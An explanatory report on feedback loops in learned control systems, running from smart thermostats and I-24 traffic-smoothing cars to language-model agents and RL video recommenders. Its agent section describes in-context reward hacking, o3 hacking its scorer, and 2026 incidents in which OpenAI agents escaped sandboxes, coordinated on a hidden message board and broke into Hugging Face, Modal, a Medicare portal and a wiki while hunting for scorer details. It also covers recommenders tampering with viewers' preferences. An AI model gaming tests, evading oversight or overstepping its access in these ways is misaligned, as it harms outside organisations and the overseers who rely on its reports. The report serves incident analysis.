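In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied how these schedules could affect the power grid. They used data from 2,200 New York customers of the thermostat maker ecobee who had agreed to share their records (Rives, 2022, *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds*). The thermostat data showed an average morning peak in heating demand 40% higher than earlier estimates, which had broadly agreed with one another, according to the industry news site Utility Dive. Lee and Zhang attribute the difference to heating systems recovering from automatic night-time setbacks, which the earlier studies had left out. The peak came at about 6:05, an hour before daylight.

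A thermostat that follows a schedule, such as raising its target from 17 to 20 degrees at six every morning, uses a rule rather than reinforcement learning. It has control feedback but no behavioural feedback.

Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 3 kW electric heater that needs to run 15 minutes an hour to hold the temperature. If the heaters switch on and off independently, about a quarter of them run at any moment and the homes draw 750 kW. If every thermostat raises its target at six, all the heaters start together and draw 3,000 kW. The grid company needs generators, cables and transformers that can supply 3,000 kW, even if the peak lasts only an hour.

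Zhang told Utility Dive that part of this problem is easy to fix. The heat pumps in Cornell's graduate housing start after a random delay, which prevents a sudden surge on the local network. But a short delay doesn't remove the longer peak. If each heater must run for an hour to warm a cold house, and the starts are spread over 15 minutes, all 1,000 run at once from 6:15 to 7:00. Spreading the starts over four hours would bring the load down to 750 kW, but some houses would then warm up long before or after anyone needed the heat.

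No single home's reward contains the cost of the peak. Let $x_i(t)$ be the power that home $i$ draws at time $t$, and $k$ the yearly cost of each kilowatt of capacity. The shared cost is

$$C = k \max_t \sum_i x_i(t)$$

At a hypothetical price of $100 per kilowatt, raising the peak from 750 to 3,000 kW costs $225,000 a year. If one household waits until the others have finished heating, it lowers the peak by 3 kW and saves the system $300. Split equally among 1,000 bills, that saves the household 30 cents a year in exchange for a colder home while it waits. A learning thermostat that optimized only for its owner's comfort and bill would therefore gain almost nothing by moving its six o'clock start.

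Higher prices at peak hours help only if they don't synchronise the homes again. If electricity became cheaper for everybody at five, the thermostats could move the peak to five. In *Scalable Identification and Control of Residential Heat Pumps*, Lee and Zhang propose using a smart thermostat and a smart electricity meter to model each home, so that a controller can plan the home's heating in advance. A controller that plans for many homes together can account for their total load.

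Utilities already use thermostats to cut demand at particular times. Users TCP's *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)* (2024) concludes from a trial that such programmes reliably shift load away from the peak when the utility calls an event. It also finds that messages about money recruited more customers than messages about the environment. ecobee, which sells one such service, estimates its potential at 2.8 GW across the United States and Canada, but this is not a measured saving.

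The 40% figure is strong evidence that earlier models had missed something about how people heat their homes, but weaker evidence of harm to the grid. The data came from volunteers with one brand of thermostat in one state, and their heating adds to peak electricity demand only if it runs on electricity. Zhang said in 2022 that the problem had not yet arrived because few homes had heat pumps. Utility Dive reported that New York's grid operator expected winter demand to overtake summer demand in the mid-2030s. The environmental harm would also depend on how the electricity was generated. Lee told Rives that utilities would meet a sudden morning peak with gas plants or similar sources, but the study found that wind speeds were highest when heating demand was highest.

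Gilbert and colleagues cite a similar problem on the roads of Los Gatos, California, where navigation software sent drivers along a shortcut that worked well for a few of them but congested the suburb when many took it.

### How a car can damp a traffic wave

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a group of universities working with carmakers, ran another road experiment, this one meant to benefit other drivers. The project put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, some of them running controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The cars controlled their own speed and following distance, while people steered.

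Their target was the stop-and-go wave, a jam that forms in dense traffic without an accident or other visible cause. One driver slows, the driver behind reacts late and brakes a little harder, and each following driver does the same. If each car slows by 10% more than the car in front, a drop of 1 mph becomes nearly 11 mph after 25 cars and 45 mph after 40, which brings traffic travelling at 45 mph to a standstill. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so it moves backwards along the road. Every car that passes through it burns extra fuel speeding up again.

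Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, reproduced these waves with a standard model of human driving. The model sets a driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

$$s^* = s_0+\max\left(0,\ vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the speed they would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap they want. $s^*$ depends on the distance $s_0$ kept at a standstill, the preferred time gap $T$ and the speed $\Delta v$ at which they are closing in. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe typical acceleration and braking, and $\delta$ sets how acceleration tapers off near $v_0$.

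With the illustrative values $a=1$, $b=2.25$, $T=1$, $s_0=2$, $v_0=35$ and $\delta=4$, in metres and seconds, a driver following at a steady 20 metres per second wants a gap of 22 metres. If the car ahead suddenly slows to 17 metres per second, the desired gap jumps to 42 metres and the driver brakes at about 2.8 metres per second squared. An automated car can interrupt this chain of braking by leaving more room and slowing earlier and more gently, so that the cars behind have less to react to.

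### What the controller observes and earns

Jang and colleagues designed two kinds of controller. One sets the car's acceleration directly. The other, which they used in the November test, adjusts the car's existing adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a chosen gap to the car ahead. The two share much of their design.

The acceleration version observes its own speed, the current and recent speeds of the car ahead, and the gap between them. It also receives a target speed from a central server. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that this server combines reports from the test cars with a commercial feed of average traffic speeds. The feed covers road segments of about half a mile, averages over all lanes and arrives roughly three minutes late. A car at 60 mph travels three miles in that time, so the server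 has to estimate current traffic to set a useful target.

The reward penalises energy use, harsh acceleration and large gaps, and its energy term includes the vehicles following behind. If an automated car burns 5% more fuel than usual but 24 followers each burn 5% less, their total falls by 4.6%, assuming all 25 normally burn the same amount. A reward based only on the automated car's fuel would penalise this result. The designers thus included an effect on other people in the specification, whereas the thermostat schedules left one out.

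The controller was trained in simulation. The researchers first recorded human driving from an instrumented car on a 14.5 km stretch of Interstate 24. In the simulator, a lead vehicle replayed one of these recordings, with an automated car and then a line of simulated human drivers behind it. Proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly adjusted the controller to raise its reward while limiting how far each update could move the policy. This behavioural loop ran before deployment, and control feedback remained once the controller was on the road.

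Lee and colleagues built the system so that the engineers could still learn during the test week, using data less than 24 hours old to choose which controller to run next. Any behavioural feedback of this sort passed through people, as it does when a police department refits its forecasts.

### Results in simulation and on roads

Jang and colleagues tested a low-speed controller, a high-speed controller and the combination they eventually deployed. In the simulations, 4% of vehicles were automated. The ranges below come from trials with two versions of the central speed planner and show changes relative to traffic without automated cars.

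| Simulated traffic | Low-speed controller: fuel | Low-speed controller: speed | Deployed controller: fuel | Deployed controller: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 7–8% less | 8–9% higher | 3% less | 9% higher |
| Stop-and-go wave | 18–23% less | 2% lower | 17–23% less | 2% lower |
| Free-flowing | 25–29% less | 28–34% lower | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed controller looked excellent on fuel economy alone, but it saved fuel largely by slowing everyone from about 72 mph to between 47 and 52 mph. The deployed combination used the high-speed controller in these conditions and gave up the saving. Someone had to decide that better fuel economy didn't justify making ordinary drivers' journeys much longer.

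The bottleneck and wave results are each based on one recorded drive. The team also used these evaluations to choose its controllers, which tends to make the chosen ones look better than they are. The lead car replays its recording regardless of what happens behind it. These percentages don't measure the 100 cars' effect on real traffic.

Jang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with real cars on a circular track, in which 21 human drivers reliably produced traffic waves. Once one car switched to a hand-designed controller, variation in speed fell by 50–80% and fuel use by 20–40%. On a closed ring, however, the controlled car keeps meeting the same traffic, and nobody can overtake it or leave.

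*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) tested another hand-designed controller on an open four-lane highway. Speed variance over the 1.4 km behind the controlled car was half that in front. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and oscillations reappeared at around 600 metres. This supports the idea that a single car can smooth the traffic behind it, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning does this better than a hand-designed controller. Traffic ahead of the car is also an imperfect comparison, since waves change as they travel.

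In an earlier test of reinforcement learning itself, Jang and colleagues drove four cars on Interstate 24. They estimated energy savings of about 11% in simulation. Replaying the cars' recorded journeys suggested that the simulator matched the road fairly closely. This makes the simulated savings more credible, but it can't establish how much fuel the surrounding drivers would have used without the test cars.

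The larger test, designed to gather better evidence, ran from 14 to 18 November with three makes of car. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that more than 150 trained drivers followed two fixed routes past a new system of roadside cameras. The cameras cover about four miles and record more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so the 100 cars had to be concentrated in place and time to approach the 4% share assumed in the simulations. Traffic also varies from day to day regardless of the cars, so a difference in fuel use between two mornings can't by itself show that the cars saved fuel. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the mathematician Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, predicted that all vehicles on the road would use less fuel but said the cars would not eliminate congestion.

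### Drivers who take the gap

The gap an automated car leaves to absorb a traffic wave encourages drivers in the next lane to move into it. Each time one does, the automated car has less room and may have to brake, sending a new disturbance backwards. Drivers stuck behind the automated car may change lanes too.

To counter this, Jang and colleagues added a reward penalty for large gaps and a rule that makes the car accelerate whenever the gap exceeds a set threshold. They also tested their controllers with a lane-changing model based on traffic data. To the extent that this model is accurate, drivers cutting in are part of the environment and no longer an exogenous effect.

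The designers can't use the model to predict how drivers' habits will change. After a year of sharing the road with cars that leave gaps, drivers might learn to look for those gaps and cut in more often, or they might copy the cars' smoother driving. A five-day test is too short to find out.

Later work on the same interstate controls traffic partly from the road instead of the car. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system in which several agents adjust speed limits to the traffic. Its effect depends on how far human drivers obey the limits. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from the Interstate 24 cameras to study how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid. It excludes quiet holidays and days with major disruptions,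 so it covers only ordinary busy days, and it does not measure what a deployed controller achieved.

### Limits on a learned controller

In the Interstate 24 design, a separate rule applies the brakes if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a safe minimum, regardless of the neural network's output. The reward penalises the network for triggering this rule, so that the network doesn't learn to rely on it.

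Engineers can similarly constrain learned control in data centres. Gilbert and colleagues note that Google uses predictions from trained models to adjust set-points and distribute load in its data centres. A set-point is a target, such as a water temperature, that ordinary control equipment maintains. Engineers can fix the permitted range in advance and have the local equipment recheck every recommendation against it before acting. If the limit is 27 degrees and a model recommends 29, the equipment can reject the change and keep its existing setting.

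Such checks protect only what the engineers considered when they set the limits. A temperature limit can keep servers from overheating, but it doesn't stop the cooling system from drawing most of its power at six on a winter morning. To prevent that, the operator would need a separate limit on power use, and would probably set one only if the grid company asked.

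## Language-model agents that act on live systems

A data-centre controller can do only a few things, so engineers can list the dangerous ones and block them. That list would be very long for a language model that runs commands on a computer. The model produces text, and a surrounding program carries out the commands in it, for example by editing a web page, answering an email or changing a file on a server. The program then adds the result to the text the model reads next. Developers call the model and the program together an agent.

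Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers set by training, before releasing it (some later update them using people's reactions, which adds a behavioural loop). Fixed weights still allow control feedback. Let $h_t$ be the model's *context* at step $t$: its instructions, its own earlier output and the results so far. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

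where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $a_t$ is the action and $o_{t+1}$ is what comes back. The weights stay the same throughout, but the context grows at every step, and the agent's behaviour can change with it.

The state includes the agent's context and the condition of every system it can reach, but the agent sees only the parts it has looked up. For example, an inbox can fill while the agent is reading a web page. The horizon can be one reply or several days of work, depending on how much time and text the operator allows. Reward is harder to map because a scorer gives the model a number during training, but in use there is often only an instruction, such as "get more people to read our posts", and signs of progress, such as replies, error messages or test results. Training has made the model good at acting on such signs, so it can behave as if it were collecting a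 reward even when nobody is calculating one.

### Reward hacking without retraining

Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt first described in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). It occurs when a deployed model uses feedback to pursue a stated or implied objective and causes harmful side effects in the process. Because the model's weights don't change, clearing the context should end the behaviour, unless the agent has saved notes that it will read later.

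One form is *output refinement*, in which the agent repeatedly revises its output. Pan and colleagues had a model write social media posts and revise them over several rounds to increase engagement, with a language model standing in for the audience. Engagement rose, but the posts also became more toxic, which nobody had requested.

A slight audience preference is enough to cause this. Suppose a post scores 0.10 on a hostility scale from 0 to 1. In each round, the agent tries one version that scores 0.05 higher and one that scores 0.05 lower, and keeps whichever gets more replies. If the harsher version wins 70% of the time, hostility rises on average by $0.7 \times 0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.02$ per round and reaches 0.30 after ten rounds.

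In the other form, *policy refinement*, feedback changes how the agent goes about the task. For example, an agent told to pay a bill gets an insufficient-funds error, so it moves money from another of the user's accounts without permission. The name is slightly misleading because the error doesn't change the policy $\pi_\theta$. The agent's strategy changes because the error is now part of its context.

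A test on a fixed set of prompts misses both forms. The tester writes the prompts before the agent acts, so they don't include the agent's ninth post, the replies to it, or an error caused by the agent's last command. In the hostility example, such a test would record a score of 0.10. Pan and colleagues recommend testing over more rounds, simulating more kinds of feedback and inserting unusual events such as errors. They simulated the audience and the bank, so their experiments show that the effect can happen but not how often it does in real use.

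Later models also exploit feedback when they can see how a tester scores them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. METR thought this was probably because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the first set. OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether the model worked out these tricks during the test or had already learned to exploit scoring in training. The same question arises for the incidents of 2026, in which agents reached real organisations.

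### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they got past both restrictions.

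Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

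The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Accounts of what the agents were pursuing differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI also calls looking up solutions a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly after clues about how the automated scorer worked, which better explains why they continued once they had the flag. Most had already got the flag by cheating, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would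 also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

Tasks with no known solution seem to have made this much more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget can keep trying for days, and every failure adds to the context it uses to choose its next attempt.

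An evaluation measures a model without updating its weights, so the July intrusion was control feedback. The message board still had some of the effect that retraining usually has, because one agent's discovery became part of another agent's context and newcomers could start from what earlier agents had learned. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Some others refused. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the records, and they warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

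Hugging Face was also outside the environment that OpenAI had specified for the test. In the thermostat example, the outside world changed slowly in response to the agent, whereas here the agents themselves brought outside systems into the control loop. A test score would not have revealed the damage. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

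OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people handling a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

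OpenAI has since quarantined the research model's weights, delayed some training and begun isolating its sandboxes more strictly. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also expanding its use of scorers that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

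After the incident, OpenAI devised a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The result is OpenAI's own measurement on a single benchmark, but it shows that a model's behaviour in a bare test environment can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a product, and vice versa.

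### What training may have contributed

Similar behaviour had appeared in training. In May and June, OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on several research models, including the one behind most of the July intrusion. On 12 May, an agent in one of these runs left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without authorisation. Rewards during training change the model's weights, so this kind of exploration is behavioural feedback.

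Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a loop can spread a bad habit. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts at some hard tasks. Cheating earns the reward half the time and honest work a tenth of the time. If each round of training makes the model use the two approaches in proportion to the reward they brought in, the share of attempts that involve cheating becomes

$$p' = \frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

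This has the same form as the expected share of new crime records in the two-district example. Cheating rises from 1% to 4.8%, then 20%, then 56%. Real training algorithms take smaller steps and cover many kinds of task, but they also push toward more cheating whenever the scorer can't detect it. On an impossible task, only cheating can be rewarded.

OpenAI found signs of this process. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files or scoring code and probed the limits of their tools. Severe forms of unauthorised communication also increased over a training run. The company writes that training reinforced the cheating, which "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in July. It attributes the unauthorised communication instead to a habit that spread from tasks on which it had trained agents to work together.

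The caution is justified because the rising rates show that the behaviour became more common during training, but not how the model would have behaved in July without that training. OpenAI could test this by training a comparable model with the rewarded cheating removed and giving it the same evaluation. According to The Decoder, METR's list of questions for such inquiries, made before the independent investigation, included whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. But the scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training. For now, control feedback in July is well documented, and reinforcement learning is a plausible contributing cause that nobody outside OpenAI has checked.

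### The Medicare portal

The intrusion into an Australian government website happened earlier but came to light later. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

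The agent retrieved non-public statistics and read parts of the portal's internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models had "attempted to look up answers" and taken actions the company did not intend. Trying a new approach after a refusal looks like policy refinement, as in the example of the unpaid bill.

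OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, almost eight weeks later, while reviewing past runs. It emailed Services Australia 30 days after that, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon. In October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he credited this change with letting the company notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The company also added precautions to its training environments. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian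 sites.

The Medicare case involved control feedback, because the agent acted on what the websites returned, but it isn't clear whether there was also a behavioural loop. There was one if the agent was in training and a scorer rewarded the answer it brought back, in which case the model may have learned to repeat the intrusion. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls the event both a training exercise and an evaluation. Infobae writes that OpenAI found it while reviewing models in training, whereas Information Age describes a review of both evaluation and training runs. These accounts don't establish whether the agent was in training, whether its answer was rewarded, or whether earlier reinforcement learning had made it more likely to get around a refusal. The Australian government's review might have settled this, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia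 to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post citing the Guardian, says that the government published only its recommendations, not its findings.

A third case is also poorly documented. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted in September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The posts show that the agents changed an outside website, but not whether they were in training or whether they then received any reward.

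## Video recommenders that learn from their viewers

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much its agents had learned from intruding on other people's systems, but the behavioural loop in video recommenders is better documented. Engineers at YouTube and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, have published the states, actions and rewards of recommenders that they trained by reinforcement learning and tested on live viewers. Their papers show that these recommenders raise engagement, meaning measured activity such as watch time, clicks and return visits. It is harder to establish whether they do so partly by changing what viewers want, and most of the evidence on that comes from simulations.

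### How a recommender comes to plan

Gilbert and colleagues describe an imaginary app that plays one video at a time. The viewer can swipe to skip, and when a video ends the next one starts. The state is the viewing history, the action is the next video to show, and an obvious reward is time watched. A designer could write a rule for choosing videos by hand, such as "show recent videos on the topic this person most often watches to the end". That rule would never find a topic the person might like but hasn't seen. A learning agent tries other topics and shows more of those that people watch.

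Many recommenders do something simpler. They predict how the viewer will respond to each candidate video right now, and show the ones with the highest predictions. Suppose video A gives 5 minutes of watching now and leaves the viewer unchanged, so the next session also gives 5. Video B gives only 3 minutes now but changes the viewer so that the next session gives 8. A one-step system picks A (5 against 3). A two-step system picks B (11 against 10) because B changes the viewer. If the system discounts the second session by $\gamma$, it prefers B when

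$$3 + 8\gamma > 5 + 5\gamma, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The one-step system may show B by chance, but it credits the 8 minutes only to whatever it recommends in the second session. The two-step system also credits B, so it learns to show B again.

Video B could be the first lesson of a guitar course, or a clip that leaves the viewer angry at some group of people and eager for more clips about them. Either way, the agent records 3 minutes and then 8, so a reward that counts minutes is the same for both.

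### YouTube's experiments

In a recommender at YouTube's scale, several candidate generators pick a few hundred videos out of many millions, and a separate ranking model puts them in order. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained one of YouTube's candidate generators with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, in this case the total over the next 4 to 10 hours. A video that the viewer saw but didn't click got zero reward. During the live tests the model kept training on new viewing data, so it had a behavioural loop with a delay of less than 24 hours.

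The data had the same defect as the police records in the two-district example, because viewers could respond only to what earlier recommenders had shown them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation from the YouTube paper that shows the effect. There are ten videos, and video $n$ is worth $n$ points. The old recommender shows worse videos more often, with video 1 appearing ten times as often as video 10. A learner that weights its examples only by reward chooses video $n$ in proportion to $n(11-n)$. It shows videos 5 and 6 most, at about 14% each, and shows the best video as rarely as the worst, at under 5% each.

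Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each example by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\,R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that followed, $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy's probability of recommending the video, and $\beta$ is the estimated probability that the old mixture of recommenders would have done so. A success with a rarely shown video therefore counts for more. Like the repair that Ensign and colleagues proposed for patrol records, this correction works only if the system also explores.

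When YouTube's model chose videos with some randomness for 5% of users and trained on the results, watch time in that group rose by 0.07%. Adding the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, but did not significantly change watch time. A further version, adapted to pages that show several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.

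Chen and colleagues interpreted the increase in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. They also counted the next change as an improvement, although viewers watched slightly fewer videos. Both interpretations may be right, but the researchers did not survey viewers in either test.

According to the survey, these effects should not be added together, because each successful change became the baseline for the next test. A larger limitation is that the test and control groups always had the same reward function, so the percentages measure refinements to a reinforcement learning system rather than YouTube's gain from counting several hours of reward instead of the next click.

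Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, came closer to testing that. Their method, SlateQ, chooses a slate, which is a page of videos shown together. The number of possible slates is enormous: there are more than a billion billion ways to choose 10 videos from 300. SlateQ avoids valuing each slate separately by estimating a long-term value for each video. When a viewer clicks video $i$, the estimate moves towards

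$$Q(s,i) \leftarrow r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s', A')\, Q(s', j)$$

where $r$ is the immediate engagement, $A'$ is the slate on the viewer's next visit, and $P(j \mid s', A')$ is the chance that they click video $j$ on it. Visits may be minutes or days apart, so the live system discounted later engagement according to the time that had passed.

For three weeks, Ie and colleagues gave a small fraction of YouTube users a homepage ranked with these long-term values. The control group got the production system, which counted only immediate engagement. The two models had the same network structure and inputs, and the ranker kept its other objectives. Users in the test group engaged for consistently and significantly longer per session, which is good evidence that a longer horizon changes what a real recommender does. The experiment does not show whether the model got better at serving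 viewers' existing interests over several visits or learned to alter those interests.

Later work tries to account for the effects of recommendations over a whole session. The YouTube correction above compares the old and new policies only at the current recommendation. A fuller correction also multiplies by the ratios for later recommendations, which can be very unstable. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, so one lucky session could dominate training. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps for an agent that learns only from stored sessions.

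### Kuaishou rewards the return visit

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that Kuaishou's engineers rewarded for shortening the time between a viewer leaving the app and opening it again. The agent's state includes the viewer's age, gender, location and recent history. Other models predict eight responses to each video, including watching, liking, commenting and following, and the agent chooses how much weight to give each prediction. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores.

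For example, suppose one video scores 0.9 for predicted watching and 0.1 for predicted commenting, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With a weight of 2 for watching and 1 for commenting, the first video ranks higher, 1.9 to 1.6. Reversing the weights puts the second video ahead, 1.7 to 1.1. The agent compares only these totals, so it needs no information about the subject of either video.

Return times make a poor training signal because they arrive hours or days late, vary with weekends and news events, and are short for heavy users whatever the app shows them. Cai and colleagues divided each return time by a predicted value, trained separate policies for heavy and light users, and added watch time and interactions as more immediate rewards. They applied no discount within a session and a factor of 0.95 between sessions, so a return twenty sessions later still counts for about 36% of its full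 weight.

In a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, users returned after an average of 2.001 days under a basic version of the method that counted only the next return. Counting later returns with a discount factor of 0.9 reduced the average to 1.961 days, and the full method reduced it to 1.892. On the live app, the learned policy's lead over a standard search method for setting ranking weights settled after 100 days at 0.45% more app openings, 0.2% more daily users and a 0.053% gain in next-day retention.

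The lead grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, so a one-week test would have missed most of it. The policy was learning throughout, which could explain the growth, but so could viewers forming a habit. The published curves aren't enough to separate these causes.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) mathematically analyses another weakness of short retention tests, which is that a new algorithm starts with the audience the old one kept. In the paper's model, better recommendations and a growing audience go together in the long run. During a test, however, the new algorithm can do better on average recommendation quality but worse on the rate at which people leave, or the reverse, because the mix of users hasn't changed yet.

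A trial from September 2024 shows why a recommender's effect on later sessions matters. *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed* (2024) describes an agent that decides when to insert a live stream into the video feed. The company tested it for five days on more than 20 million users. One comparison policy inserted a live stream at every request and greatly increased live viewing. A company that measured only live viewing would have chosen this policy, even though it significantly reduced both time in the app and retention.

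Retention is therefore useful for avoiding some bad short-term choices, but less useful for judging whether people are glad they came back. Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction, but someone who opens the app because they can't stop also has a short return time. Such compulsive use is one reason courts and regulators have taken an interest in addictive design.

Other Kuaishou results are small in percentage terms but affect many people because the audience is so large, and researchers sometimes miscalculate how many. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) treats the relationship between a viewer and a particular creator as something to build over time. In a short-video test in late 2024, this approach raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper says that such a retention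 gain reflects millions of additional active users, but 0.021% of Kuaishou's little over 400 million daily users is about 84,000.

The newer *generative* recommenders produce a recommendation or a whole list step by step, much as a language model produces a sentence. *RecGPT* (2024) reports that this approach raised comments by 0.772% and watch time by 0.017% in a five-day test on Kuaishou in 2023. In *SWIM* (2026), one model generates about 70 possible lists from 60 candidate videos and a second model picks the best. Replacing the second model increased time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048% in a week-long test on 5% of the traffic. The average user spends more than two hours a day on Kuaishou, so a 0.351% increase is about 25 seconds per person per day, which would total 2.8 million hours a day across 400 million people.

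Neither of these tests isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The word "generative" describes how a system produces its output, not what reward it learned from. A platform can raise engagement with or without reinforcement learning, but optimising over a long horizon adds a reason to choose a video for its effect on the viewer.

### An incentive to change the viewer

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term *user tampering* for a recommender manipulating people's opinions as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. They start from the fact that the recommender can't observe people's preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. The recorded state is the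 same for both, but their hidden preferences determine what each will click next. If recommendations also influence those preferences, a recommendation can affect later reward by changing the person's opinions.

User tampering differs from tampering with the reward because it changes how likely the person is to click, while the definition of a click stays as the designer wrote it. Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish having an incentive to tamper with users from acting on it. An agent *exploits* user tampering if it would have learned a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A researcher can test this in a simulation by switching the effect off, but not for the viewers of a real platform.

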